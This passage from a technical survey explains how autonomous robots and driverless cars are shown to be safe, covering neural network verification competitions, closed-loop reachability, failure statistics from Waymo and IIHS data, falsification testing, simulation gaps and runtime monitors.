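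The best tools avoid much of this splitting by bounding each ReLU with straight lines. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both parts of the example gives:

y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel out, and the proof does not need to be split into cases. But the same linear bounds cannot prove that y ≤ x1 + x2, which is also true, because they allow y = 1 when both inputs are zero. Considering separately the cases where x1 or x2 is larger does prove it. Leading tools therefore calculate linear bounds first, split the problem only where the bounds are too loose, and then calculate new bounds for each part.

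### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

The field's best-known test problem is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises aircraft when to turn. The benchmark has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, five inputs describing the aircraft and five outputs that score the possible advice. Guy Katz and colleagues published ten properties for these networks in 2017. One is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Later researchers checked four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 tasks. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

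At the field's annual competition in 2026, three tools each solved all 186 tasks with a limit of 116 seconds per task, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Eleven teams entered, up from eight the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

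The networks ranged from about 100 parameters (the numbers that training sets) to 138 million. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. However, about a third of the tasks involved very small networks that classify sentences. Without those, the share falls to 91 per cent. Its results varied widely between benchmarks:

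| Benchmark | Parameters | Tasks | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

How hard a network is to verify depends on the operations it contains and how large a set of inputs the proof must cover, not just on its size. The tool solved every task for the largest network but only 61.5 per cent of those for the vision transformers, which are more than a thousand times smaller but contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU.

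Participants voted on which benchmarks to include, and the designers of several image benchmarks had removed cases that a simple method could prove. The 94 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how often a tool would succeed on an engineer's own network.

Verification tools can also be wrong. The competition's organisers deducted 150 points for a wrong answer and gave 10 for a correct one, yet eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer tasks but made ten errors elsewhere. The vision transformer benchmark would probably not reveal a false proof, because its designers had removed most of the cases with counterexamples. Many tools also treat a network's arithmetic as exact, although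 real computers round the results.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 tasks with no wrong answers. Two people built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding agent. If AI agents can produce competitive verifiers this quickly, checking each result separately becomes more important. The organisers eventually want to require every tool to output a proof that another program can check.

### When the network steers a vehicle

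Most of the competition's tasks deal with a network on its own. When a network steers a vehicle, each output changes the vehicle's position, which changes the next input. To verify this closed loop, a tool starts with a set of possible positions and speeds. It bounds the commands the network could give, calculates where the vehicle could be after one step, and repeats from there.

Small overestimates can build up quickly. Suppose the milk robot starts within 1 m of the middle of the pavement, and its network has learned to correct half of any deviation at each step. After ten steps the robot is within 1 mm of the middle. But a crude analysis treats the robot's position and its correction as unrelated. The position could be anywhere from −1 to 1 m and the correction anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5 m, so the calculated range for the new position is −1.5 to 1.5 m. This range grows by half at every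 step, and after ten steps it extends about 58 m to each side.

Better tools track how the correction depends on the position, analyse several steps together, or divide the starting positions into smaller sets. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared four such tools on 12 systems.

One of the systems is a cruise control whose neural network has five layers of 20 neurons each. The specification requires the car to keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead suddenly slows down. All four tools proved that it does, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds of computing. The proofs cover a narrow range of situations, in which the car behind starts at 30 to 30.2 m/s and the car ahead at 32 to 32.2 m/s.

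Another system, VerticalCAS, advises a pilot once a second whether to climb or descend. In the test, the aircraft is descending towards another aircraft about 130 ft below, and must stay more than 100 ft away from it vertically for ten steps. The result depends on how fast the aircraft is descending and how strongly the pilot responds to the advice:

| Initial descent | Middle of the permitted responses | Worst permitted response |
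|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 ft/s | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 ft/s | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 ft/s | Violated | Violated |

At 22.5 ft/s, the same networks are safe with one pilot and unsafe with another, which a proof about the networks alone could not have shown.

No tool could verify a spacecraft docking system for its full set of starting conditions. The spacecraft behaved well in simulations, but the range of positions calculated by one tool grew too wide to be useful. Another tool succeeded after the range of starting speeds was halved. Sasaki and colleagues blame the difficulty on the system's unusual safety limit, which changes with distance.

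Closed-loop analysis is still limited to small networks. None of the networks in these 12 systems has more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers. Engineers can make verification easier by choosing a suitable training method. For a robot that drives around an obstacle, one tool took 412 seconds to verify a conventionally trained network, but only 2.3 seconds for one trained on sets of states instead of single states.

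### Why perception is harder

All these controllers receive a few exact numbers, such as distance and speed. A robot that detects pedestrians receives an image, and engineers have no specification to check its network against. They can write "the distance is at least 2 m" as a formula, but nobody can write a formula that identifies the images containing a pedestrian. If such a formula existed, engineers could run it on the robot instead of training a network.

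Researchers therefore usually prove a weaker property called local robustness. They take an image that the network classifies correctly and try to prove that the network gives the same answer for every image made by changing the pixel values slightly, often by up to 1/255 of their full range. There are an enormous number of these images, but they all look the same to a person. A proof about one photograph of a pedestrian therefore does not cover the same person in a different coat, in heavy rain or half hidden by a van.

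Even this limited property often fails. One of the traffic sign networks in the 2026 competition classified 96 per cent of German test images correctly. The 45 traffic sign tasks used nine images, each with five sizes of disturbance. The winning tool did not prove the property for any of these tasks, and in 36 of them it found a disturbance that changed the classification.

Training networks to be more robust can make them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained so that tools can prove their robustness. One network, trained for disturbances of up to 2/255, classified 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, and the verification tool α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66.0 per cent. A network with the same design, trained for disturbances of up to 8/255, classified 57.2 per cent correctly, and the tool could prove robustness for 35.5 per cent.

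Some benchmarks use physical changes instead of arbitrary pixel changes. In MetaRoom, the camera moves or turns slightly in an indoor scene, and the winner proved 93 of 100 tasks and refuted six. But the movements are as small as 0.01 mm, which the milk robot, travelling at 1.5 m/s, would cover in about seven millionths of a second.

### Modelling the camera

Another approach adds a model of the camera to the closed loop. A second network generates the image that the camera would capture from each position, so a tool can analyse the whole chain from position to image to command. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems (2025)* applies this to a simulated braking system and three simple control problems. Its model generates exactly one image for each state, which makes the analysis easier but leaves out changes in lighting and weather.

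*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) includes such changes by using an image generator that takes the vehicle's state and a few physical quantities, such as the lighting, each with a fixed range. A proof then covers every combination within those ranges. Earlier work used generators whose random inputs had no clear physical meaning, so nobody could say which conditions a proof covered.

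They tested their procedure on an emergency braking system. The procedure first simulates many starting states to find crashes, then tries to prove the remaining states safe. With greyscale images and an existing image generator, it resolved every starting state, while the best earlier tool left 38 per cent unresolved. With colour images and their own generator, it resolved over 80 per cent. Nobody had previously published verification results for the colour version.

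The procedure divides the starting states into small regions and counts a region as resolved if it either proves the region safe or finds a crash in it, so a resolved region may be unsafe. The proofs also concern images from a generator that was trained on simulated images. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds for the real system only as far as the generator is faithful. They measured how closely its images matched simulated images not used in its training, but this test does not prove that the generator is faithful.

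A simpler option is to leave out the images and assume a limit on the perception error, much as engineers can allow for a position error of 10 cm when they prove a safe distance. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) analyses controllers for aircraft taxiing and rover navigation in this way. But such a limit does not cover cases where the camera misses a pedestrian.

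### Robots steered by large models

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. These models often have billions of parameters and can be given instructions about almost anything. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) found that many verification tools handle only simple networks of shallow or moderate depth. It predicts that researchers will accept weaker guarantees to handle larger models.

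Some work in this area uses "verification" for something much weaker than proof. In *Do What You Say* (2025), a robot's model proposes ten sequences of actions, and the system runs each one in a simulation. A second AI model, GPT-4o, then judges from images of the results whether the robot did what it had planned. This can filter out bad actions, but GPT-4o can make mistakes, with no guaranteed limit on how often.

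*LEAP* (2026) criticises several kinds of AI-controlled robot for testing an action only by carrying it out, so that they discover it is invalid only after it fails. The paper proposes controlling robots through Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs.

Corsi and colleagues' system, FEARL, avoids the need to verify the large model by dividing the robot's software into two parts. The large model interprets the images and the instruction and summarises them as a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 neurons combines this list with readings from safety sensors and chooses the action. For an indoor robot, the safety sensors are 11 laser beams that measure the distance to obstacles.

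The tool verifies only the small network. A typical specification would forbid moving forward when the front beams detect something close. The small network must satisfy the specification for every possible list of numbers from the large model, so the proof still applies if the large model misinterprets the scene or the instruction. Where the tool cannot certify the small network, a separate program checks each action during operation and replaces unsafe ones.

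The guarantee is probabilistic and, with a chosen level of confidence, limits the share of certified inputs for which the network is unsafe. The robot may spend a larger share of its time in violation, because it may meet some inputs far more often than others. Suppose at most 0.1 per cent of the inputs are unsafe, but the robot meets some inputs up to 50 times as often as it would if all were equally common. Corsi and colleagues' formula then guarantees only that violations occupy at most 5 per cent of the robot's time.

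They only tested the rest. With the extra checks on, the robots had no safety violations in three simulated settings and still performed their tasks nearly as well. The indoor system also worked on a physical robot without retraining. These are good results, but no proof shows that the robot follows its instructions or that its sensors are accurate. Eleven beams could also miss a thin obstacle, such as a dog's lead stretched across the pavement.

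### How much a proof about a network is worth

Critics of this research argue that proofs about isolated networks establish little about the safety of a whole system. Sasaki and colleagues note that most of the work checks only a network's inputs and outputs, and that reasoning about its use in a physical system remains a key challenge. The VerticalCAS results support this view, since they depend on the pilot as well as the networks. Local robustness is even weaker evidence of safety on the road, because a network could be provably robust around a thousand photographs of pedestrians and still fail to detect the next pedestrian it encounters.

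The case for these proofs is strongest where engineers can say what a network should do. The aerospace company Collins gave the competition networks that predict how much longer an aircraft part will last. Engineers can require the prediction to move in the right direction as the sensor readings change, and to stay within a given range under given conditions. Seven tools solved all 62 of these tasks, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. The counterexamples are also useful, because each is a specific fault that engineers can investigate. This is true even for perception. If a traffic sign network changes its answer after an invisible change to the image, it has a fault, whether or not anyone can define a traffic sign.

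Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different networks. For a small controller with measured inputs, a closed-loop proof can be strong evidence of how the vehicle will behave. For a network that recognises pedestrians, existing proofs show little more than that its output stays stable under small changes to known images, so engineers still depend on tests and monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs.

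Engineers can design a robot to depend less on the second kind of network. If the milk robot stops for anything its laser detects within 2 m, they can specify and verify that behaviour without defining a pedestrian. This doesn't work for duties that depend on who or what is there. To give way to somebody with a walking frame, the robot has to recognise the walking frame, which it can't do from the laser's distance readings.

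## Testing, simulation and the statistics of rare failures

Engineers who cannot write a specification for recognising a pedestrian can still test the robot on a street and count its failures. This works well for failures that happen every day, but the most serious ones are rare. A long test without a serious failure may mean that the robot is safe or that the test was too short.

### How much failure-free operation a claim needs

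Let p be the highest acceptable chance of an accident in one hour. A machine exactly at that limit gets through one hour safely with probability 1 − p, and through n independent hours with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, engineers choose n so that such a machine would have at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so the test needs about 3/p hours.

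Demonstrating the motorway target from the committee's roadmap, fewer than one accident per million hours, therefore takes three million hours without an accident. A hundred vehicles running day and night log 876,000 hours a year, so the test would take about 3.4 years. A single accident during the test would raise the requirement to 4.7 million hours, or 5.4 years.

The 95 per cent means that a car at or above the permitted accident rate would fail the test at least 95 per cent of the time. It is not the probability that a car that passes is safe. Good cars often fail too. A car with half the permitted rate has only a 22 per cent chance of completing three million hours without an accident, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74 per cent chance.

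### Where the rule's assumptions fail

The rule treats every hour as an independent trial, but a hundred vehicles with the same software on the same roads meet the same weather. Suppose that one day in 2,000 brings freezing fog, and that each car averages one accident per 100 hours on those days and none on other days. The long-run average is five accidents per million hours, five times the limit. But the test lasts only about 1,250 days, so there is a 54 per cent chance of no freezing fog, in which case the cars would pass. If the hours really were independent, cars with the same average accident rate would pass less than once in a million attempts.

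The rule also assumes that the software stays the same. If developers release a new version every month, each version runs for about 73,000 hours, and a month without accidents supports only a claim of fewer than one accident per 24,000 hours, about forty times weaker than the target. Engineers can add the months together only if they assume that no update made the car worse, which is often what they want to find out.

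Finally, the test conditions have to match the conditions of use. If 99 per cent of the three million hours were dry, the cars drove for only 30,000 hours in rain, enough to support a claim of fewer than one accident per 10,000 wet hours. A service that spends a fifth of its time in rain could have 20 accidents per million hours without contradicting the accident-free test. Human supervisors distort the record further, because when one takes over, engineers have to work out afterwards whether the car would have crashed.

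### The "Driving to Safety" calculation

In 2016 this arithmetic seemed to rule out road testing as a way to prove that driverless cars were safe. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, asked how far such cars would have to drive to match or beat American drivers. For every 100 million miles, those drivers had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes. The answers, all at 95 per cent confidence, were:

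| What the test should show | Miles, for deaths | Miles, for injuries | Miles, for crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The true rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 per cent below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 275 million miles come from the 3/p rule, where p is the chance of a death in one mile. The second row uses the relative error of a count of x events, which is about 1.96/√x. An error of 20 per cent therefore requires 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The last row also requires an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

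A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. Google's fleet, the best known at the time, had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety". Fortune (2016) reported Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety and reliability.

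The calculation was sound, but its most discouraging distances come from assuming that the cars are only slightly safer than human drivers. In Kalra and Paddock's formula, the distance is proportional to (1 − A)/A², where A is the fractional improvement over human drivers. Cars that halve the human rate need about a tenth of the distance needed by cars that reduce it by 20 per cent. Cars with a 5 per cent improvement would need 215 billion miles to demonstrate it in the death rate. Road testing is therefore practical for showing large improvements in fairly common outcomes, given a large enough fleet.

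### What driverless fleets have shown

Waymo, which began as Google's project, now has such a fleet. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crash rates with those of all human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, using crashes in police records. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city.

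| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo crashes | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from the company's published percentages and differences. The intervals come from the usual formula for rare events and leave out uncertainty in the human rate, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger. The top row has the widest interval because it depends on only three crashes.

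Because people do not report every crash to the police, Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes, assuming that 32 per cent go unreported. That estimate comes from national data and may not fit these cities. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. Waymo does not adjust the rates for airbag deployments and serious injuries for underreporting.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) takes a different approach to the problem that companies had to report even trivial contact. The researchers read the descriptions of 977 incidents involving several companies' vehicles and discarded those that took place off public roads, were not really crashes or happened under manual control. For each of the remaining 736,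 they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Even counting "maybe" as yes, they classed 78 per cent as too minor for a police call.

That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.25 to 0.40. For crashes with a known injury, the ratio is 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). Waymo's cars hardly ever rear-ended another vehicle. Other drivers rear-ended them 40 per cent less often than they did human-driven cars, though the interval for that estimate just includes no difference.

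In both analyses, Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, but the benchmarks differ widely. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS analysis by Teoh and colleagues puts it at 1.27. Waymo's figure includes the reporting correction and concentrates on the busy streets its cars use. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, and comes from an earlier period. Anyone quoting an exact percentage should therefore say which benchmark it refers to.

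The data have other limits:

- Empty cars: nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the IIHS sample, so fewer people could get hurt. This does not explain the drop in crashes that opened an airbag.
- Easy roads: the cars drive on city streets that the company has already mapped, a restriction that analysts raised in Quartz (2026). The comparison leaves out motorways, and none of the cities has much snow.
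- Deaths: at the national rate that RAND used, people would have about three deaths in 271 million miles. Waymo says that it has too few miles for a separate comparison of fatal crashes.
- The human average: it includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues stress that a lower crash rate than this does not make a vehicle "safe".

The results also apply to only one company. Waymo is the only large American robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Its rival Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that people might have reported to the police, but they could not calculate a rate without Cruise's mileage. Regulators could fix this cheaply by requiring every operator to report miles by month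 and place, which the paper recommends.

### Scenario-based testing

Most hours on the road contain nothing dangerous, so engineers save a great deal of time by testing only the dangerous moments. In scenario-based testing, they describe a type of situation, such as a person stepping out from behind a parked van, and vary details like the person's speed, the autonomous vehicle's speed, the light and the width of the gap.

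Suppose this situation arises once every 100 hours and is the only cause of accidents. To keep below one accident per million hours, the robot must fail in fewer than one in 10,000 of these encounters. By the 3/p rule, 30,000 simulated encounters without a failure would support the claim that it does. At one minute each, they would take 500 hours instead of three million.

The saving depends on knowing how often the situation arises and on having listed every situation that matters. Even within one scenario, testing every combination of ten values for each of five details takes 100,000 tests, and these could still miss a failure that occurs only at an exact combination between those tested.

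### Falsification, step by step

Falsification uses the result of each test to choose the next one. The search looks for the lowest robustness score, since a negative score means a failure.

For example, a simulated milk robot drives along a pavement at 1.5 m/s. Fifteen metres ahead, a child stands 4 m to the side of its path and then runs straight across at 2 m/s. The tester controls only how long the child waits before running, from 0 to 10 seconds. The specification requires the robot to stay at least 0.5 m from the child, so the score is the smallest distance between them minus 0.5 m. Unknown to the tester, a fault makes the robot ignore anyone who approaches from the side.

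A simple search starts with three waiting times chosen at random. It takes the one with the lowest score, tries half a second more and half a second less, moves to whichever lowers the score, and continues in that direction:

| Test | Child waits | Smallest distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 s | 7.2 m | 6.7 |
| 2 | 5 s | 3.6 m | 3.1 |
| 3 | 9 s | 1.2 m | 0.7 |
| 4 | 9.5 s | 1.8 m | 1.3 |
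| 5 | 8.5 s | 0.6 m | 0.1 |
| 6 | 8 s | 0 m | −0.5 |

The sixth test results in a collision. Random testing would need 12 attempts on average, because only waiting times between about 7.6 and 8.4 seconds cause a failure. The search's advantage over random testing grows quickly with the number of details that must be right. If three details each had to fall within a range that narrow, only about one random test in 1,700 would fail, but a search could still use the falling score to move toward a failure.

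The search can also get stuck. If every small change raises the score, it may settle on a near miss and never reach a collision elsewhere. Practical tools therefore restart from new points or occasionally accept a worse score. They do badly when the score doesn't change as a failure gets closer, for example when a camera works perfectly until one particular pattern on a coat makes it fail. Finding no failures does not prove the robot safe, and a failure that the search does find may depend on unrealistic conditions, such as a child running at 12 m/s.

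### Adaptive stress testing and importance sampling

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. Ritchie Lee and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. At each moment of a simulation, an algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as a sensor error or a sudden movement by a pedestrian. The algorithm receives a higher reward for likely disturbances than for unlikely ones, and a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. The reward for each disturbance is the logarithm of its probability, so adding the rewards is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

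For example, a robot might hit a pedestrian because the person makes a leap that happens once in a million encounters, or because its camera misses the person three times in a row. If the camera has the 2 per cent miss rate used earlier and the misses are independent, the second path has a probability of one in 125,000. It is eight times as likely as the first, so engineers should usually fix it first. The robot's total failure rate is higher than the probability of the most likely path, because there are many other paths to failure.

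Engineers can estimate that rate with importance sampling, in which they make dangerous events common in the simulation and then correct the count for the events' true frequency. Suppose a pedestrian steps out on one trip in 10,000, and the robot hits the pedestrian on one in 100 of those trips. The true rate is one collision per million trips, and ordinary simulation would need 96 million trips to estimate it to within 20 per cent.

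Now let a pedestrian step out on half of the simulated trips. The robot hits somebody on one trip in 200, so 96 collisions take only 19,200 trips. Each collision counts for less, because the simulation has made its cause 5,000 times more common:

weight = real probability ÷ simulated probability = 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 1/5,000

The estimate is (96 ÷ 19,200) × 1/5,000, which is again one in a million, from 5,000 times fewer trips.

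Researchers have measured gains of this size on more realistic problems. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Shuo Feng and colleagues trained simulated traffic to make dangerous moves at critical moments, then weighted the results to correct for the added danger. They tested a real automated car on tracks among these simulated vehicles and report that the method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

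Even with such gains, the estimate is only as accurate as the probabilities behind it. If pedestrians actually step out on one trip in 1,000, the estimate above is ten times too low, however many trips the engineers simulate. They still need observations from real streets to find out how often people step out.

### The gap between simulation and reality

These methods usually run in simulation, and the spacecraft arm showed that good results there may not carry over to the hardware. Farrell and colleagues, who reported that case, also describe a drone that inspects mines, where GPS does not work and a collision could cause a fire or an explosion. Its developers needed evidence that it could find its way back after a failure, such as losing its signal, so they combined a simulated mine with laboratory experiments.

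A small error in a simulation can change a test's result. If a simulated robot brakes at 2 m/s² and the real one at only 1.6 m/s², then at a speed of 2 m/s the simulated robot stops in 1 m and the real one in 1.25 m. A test passed with 20 cm to spare in simulation would end in a collision on the street. Images, reflections and people are harder to simulate accurately than brakes.

Engineers check a simulator by comparing its parts with measurements, for instance by braking the real robot on wet and dry ground. They can also replay a recorded journey and see whether the simulated robot ends up in the same place. Replays become unreliable once the robot departs from the recording, because the recorded pedestrians will not react to it. Engineers can also repeat a sample of the simulated tests, including some that the robot failed, on a real track to see whether the outcomes match.

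The 3/p rule limits what these comparisons can show. If 100 track tests all match the simulation, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of similar tests would disagree. That is useful for finding faults, but far too weak to support a simulated failure rate of one in a million. Falsification makes the problem worse because it searches for extreme conditions, where engineers have the fewest measurements and the simulator is most likely to be wrong. Engineers should therefore try to reproduce an important failure physically before redesigning the robot to prevent it.

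Simulation can still help answer questions that driving can't yet settle. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The company reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging evidence about deaths, but it depends on the reconstructions and covers only crashes that people had, so it cannot reveal new kinds of crash that only software would cause.

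### Checking three methods against one another

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) applies model checking, simulation and physical experiments to the same task, in which a robot called BERT 2 helps a person assemble a table. The robot picks up a table leg, holds it out and waits for the person to say they are ready. It should let go only if its sensors show that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling gently.

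The main requirement was that at least 95 per cent of handovers should succeed in a factory, or 60 per cent in a research laboratory. Other requirements were that the robot should keep hold of the leg if the person was not ready, and move its hand at less than 250 mm/s within 10 cm of the person. The researchers compared the methods on the success rate first, because two models can both pass a yes-or-no test while giving very different success rates.

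For model checking, the researchers wrote a model of about 300 lines, which assumed an attentive person and sensors that were right 95 per cent of the time. That figure was a first estimate, because they had no sensor measurements. The simulation ran the robot's real code with a simulated person. The researchers began with these two methods because experiments with the real robot cost more.

A change that helps the robot meet one requirement can make it break another. If three independent sensors are each right 95 per cent of the time, all three will recognise a ready person on only 86 per cent of readings, which is too few for the factory. Letting the robot take a second reading raises the figure to 98 per cent, but repeated readings also give it more chances to let go by mistake. If the person is holding the leg and looking away, one reading has a 4.5 per cent chance of wrongly approving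 the release. Over ten independent readings, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 37 per cent.

The three methods gave conflicting evidence. A conflict could come from a wrong model of the robot or person, a badly translated requirement, or an error in a tool, so Webster and colleagues examined all of these for each conflict. They refined the models and requirements and repeated the checks until the methods agreed.

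Comparing the three methods is a good way to find mistakes that a single method would miss. Their final agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because once researchers have adjusted a model to match an experiment, that experiment is no longer an independent test of the model. A new set of handovers with different people would be a better test. All three methods also started from the same written requirements, so their results could match perfectly even if the requirements were wrong and the robot did the wrong thing.

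### Is operating evidence the only test that matters?

Some people think the record on the road should settle whether driverless cars are safe. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of American state highway safety offices, wants the public to judge the cars by "consistent data collected over millions of miles" rather than by single incidents or viral videos, Smart Cities Dive reported. This is a strong argument, because a crash rate over hundreds of millions of miles also includes the effects of whatever engineers left out of their models.

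Others, including Leahy and colleagues, object that this evidence arrives too late, because the public bears the risk while it accumulates. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, long before anyone had enough miles to calculate a death rate. Supporters of early use reply that people also die during a delay, and Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing cars that drive only slightly better than humans prevented more harm than waiting for much better ones. But the model assumes that the cars already drive better than humans, and that needs evidence before the release.

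The road record is harder to apply to the next software version. Waymo pools the miles from all its versions because splitting them would leave too few for reliable statistics. The results have at least been stable. ScienceBlog's *Waymo Study Shows 96% Crash Reduction at Intersections* reports that Kusano and colleagues found 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections over the first 56.7 million miles, with an interval of 87 to 99 per cent. The figure for all 271.3 million miles is also 96 per cent. This suggests that the company's process for approving updates has worked so far, though one bad update could still worsen the results.

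How quickly a bad update would show up in Waymo's crash data depends on the kind of crash it causes. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week. If the figure is four million, they have about three injury crashes a week at the current rate, while human drivers would have about 15 over the same distance. An update that made the cars drive as badly as the average person would be noticeable within a week or two. Crashes that cause serious injuries are much rarer, at about one every five months, so an update that doubled their rate could go unnoticed for years.

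Operating evidence is therefore the best measure of how safe a large fleet has been, but a poor basis for deciding whether to release a new version. Waymo decides on each release using other tests and a structured safety argument, then uses the road record to check whether that process works. A robot that inspects one nuclear plant, or a care robot with a few dozen users, will never accumulate such a record, so its developers will have to rely on the other methods.

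Developers with large fleets could make the record more useful by publishing, before each release, the crash rate that their simulations predict. If the predictions proved accurate over several releases, regulators would have a reason to trust the next one, at least for failures that happen often enough to be counted.

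## Monitoring and safe fallback during operation

Evidence gathered before release can stop applying once the robot is in use, because brakes wear, software changes and people behave in ways nobody tested. Runtime monitors can catch some of these problems, and a fallback gives the robot something safe to do when a check fails.

### How a specification becomes a monitor

Suppose the milk robot must stop within three seconds whenever somebody comes within 2 m. With times in seconds, the specification is G (near → F[0,3] stopped). A monitor for it reads the distance to the nearest person from the laser, the speed from the wheels, and a clock. It moves between three states:

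- Idle: nobody is near, or the robot has stopped for them.
- Waiting: somebody is near and the three-second timer is running.
- Violated: the timer ran out before the robot stopped. The monitor stays in this state whatever happens next.

The verdict is "false" once the run can no longer satisfy the monitored property, "true" once it can no longer violate it, and "undecided" until then. Some monitors divide "undecided" into a provisional pass, as in the idle state, and a provisional fail, as in the waiting state. The provisional verdict becomes final when the run ends.

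A monitor cannot confirm an "always" rule like this one before the run ends, since the robot might still break it. Without the deadline, it could not confirm a violation either, and would remain undecided until someone switched the robot off. Poor information can also leave a monitor undecided, as happened with one safety property in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024), which simulates a rover inspecting a nuclear plant.

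Monitors need little computation compared with model checking because they follow only the current run. The monitor above stores its current state and a timer. It also needs no model of the robot, only events it can observe, as *Extending Attack-Fault Trees with Runtime Verification* (2022) points out. Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS), in which components communicate by sending messages, so a monitor can read those messages.

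The delay matters more. A laser that scans ten times a second may register a person 0.1 seconds late. The software that enforced SLEEC rules on the rehabilitation robot took another 76 milliseconds on average to select a duty. At 1.5 m/s, the milk robot would travel 26 cm during the two delays combined, and engineers have to add that to its safe distance. The monitor also returns "false" only after the robot has broken the rule, so preventing a collision requires a monitor that predicts violations.

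### What monitors found on the debris-grasping arm

In *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022) applied monitors to the spacecraft arm mentioned earlier. The software was almost finished when they began verifying it. They mapped its hardware and software components in AADL, a language for describing system architecture, and wrote the 20 requirements in FRET. They then used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool, to verify a model of the image processing and the choice of grasp. For eight requirements, including one they had also proved, they created monitors with a tool called ROSMonitoring.

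The test of the monitors used a single injected fault, which reduced the grip force to 40 N, below the required 180 N. The target slipped out of the gripper during the pull. Two monitors reported violations, one for the force and one for the pulling distance. The monitors read log files after the run, so they could not have prevented the slip. A live monitor might not have prevented it either, because the log shows the target slipping free right after the low force reading.

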